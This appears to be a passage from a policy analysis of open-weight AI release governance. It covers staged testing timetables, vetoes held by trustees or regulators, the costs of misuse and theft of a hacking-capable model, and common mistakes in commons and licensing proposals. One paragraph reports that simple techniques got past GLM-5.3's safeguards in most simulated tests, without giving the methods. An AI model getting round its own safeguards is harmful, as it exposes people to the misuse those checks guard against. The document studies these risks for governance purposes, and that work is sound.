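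Z.ai used a short version of this timetable for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest hacking models. After the release, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for a competitor, but their result fits what other testers have found about open models. Two weeks of testing gives little protection if no result can stop the release, so the timetable names someone with the power to stop it.

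### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Frisian model | General model | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Don't publish yet if it is over 2.4 months ahead | Use the one-month test if the lead is under 3.3 months | No change while it has a lead |
| Attacker advantage | Don't publish yet if misuse costs over $1.2 million | Publish at once if the high estimate of *h* falls below $200 million | Publish if the high estimate of *h* falls below $500 million, but never with biology |
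| Trustees lose the veto | No change | Give the veto to a regulator | Give the veto to a regulator |
| Public body's competence | No change | Stay closed if its test is right less than two times in three | With biology, let it hold the weights if it is clearly more secure |

Changing the lag matters less than the public argument about it suggests. It scales the net harm but can't turn harm into benefit, so for the general model it affects only how long to test. The right lag to use is also uncertain. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a longer gap for GLM-5.3 on hacking. With a lag of 93 days, the one-month test is worth about $41 million and the two-month test about $37 million.

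Changing the estimate of attacker advantage reverses the choice more often. Immediate publication would become the better option if the high estimate fell by half for the general model, or by three quarters for the hacking model. Faster repairs would help, since Chrome withstood attacks with a budget similar to the one that broke Firefox. No comparable repair is available for a pandemic virus, so the biology version stays closed.

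Without a veto, a company that wanted users quickly could publish the general model on the first day. The expected result would change from a $105 million benefit to a $250 million harm, even with the same model and owner. Advance notice alone would not prevent this, and it seems to be all that Anthropic's charter gives its trustees when the company transfers a model.

The public body's competence matters first in testing. If its two-month test of the general model were right only 60 percent of the time, publishing after a pass would do an expected $30 million of harm. Current testers seem better than that at comparing models. CAISI, the American public tester, and AISI, on its narrow tasks, both matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same closed model from February 2026, though their agreement doesn't prove that they can predict real damage.

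The other is guarding the weights. Suppose thieves have a 3 percent chance a year of stealing the hacking model from the company, a theft does as much harm as the high estimate for a release, and moving the model to a public body costs $300 million a year in slower work. Without biology, the expected loss from theft is 0.03 × $9 billion = $270 million a year, so the move would not be worth its cost even if the public body's security were perfect. With biology, the expected loss is $2.07 billion a year, and the move is worthwhile if the public body's own chance of a theft is below about 2.6 percent a year. If the body can't show that its chance is that low, the weights should stay with the company.

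### Common mistakes and how to spot them

People often treat downloadable models as commons, but downloading a model doesn't make someone a member of a group that manages it. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for GLM-5.3, showed 410,074 downloads in a month, which is not a count of members. One way to check a proposal for a commons is to ask whom the group could expel and what that person would lose. If anyone expelled would keep a working copy, the proposal describes open access.

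Another mistake is to treat share ownership as control of the weights. A fund with half the non-voting shares in the general model's company would get half the dividends on those shares, but the directors could publish the model without consulting it. A plan makes this mistake if it specifies a percentage and a dividend but not who votes on a release or a sale.

If a plan's only safeguard against misuse is a licence clause forbidding it, the plan relies on an untested licence. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Before release, the developer should test whether the model is safe enough, assuming that people will ignore the clause.

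The last mistake is to assign a duty without a means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework didn't commit Meta to disclosing one. A sentence saying that the holder "must act responsibly" is a warning sign if no inspector, claimant or penalty follows it. For the hacking model, the rule requiring the holder to guard the weights should name an inspector who can enter the data centre and a regulator who can switch the service off.
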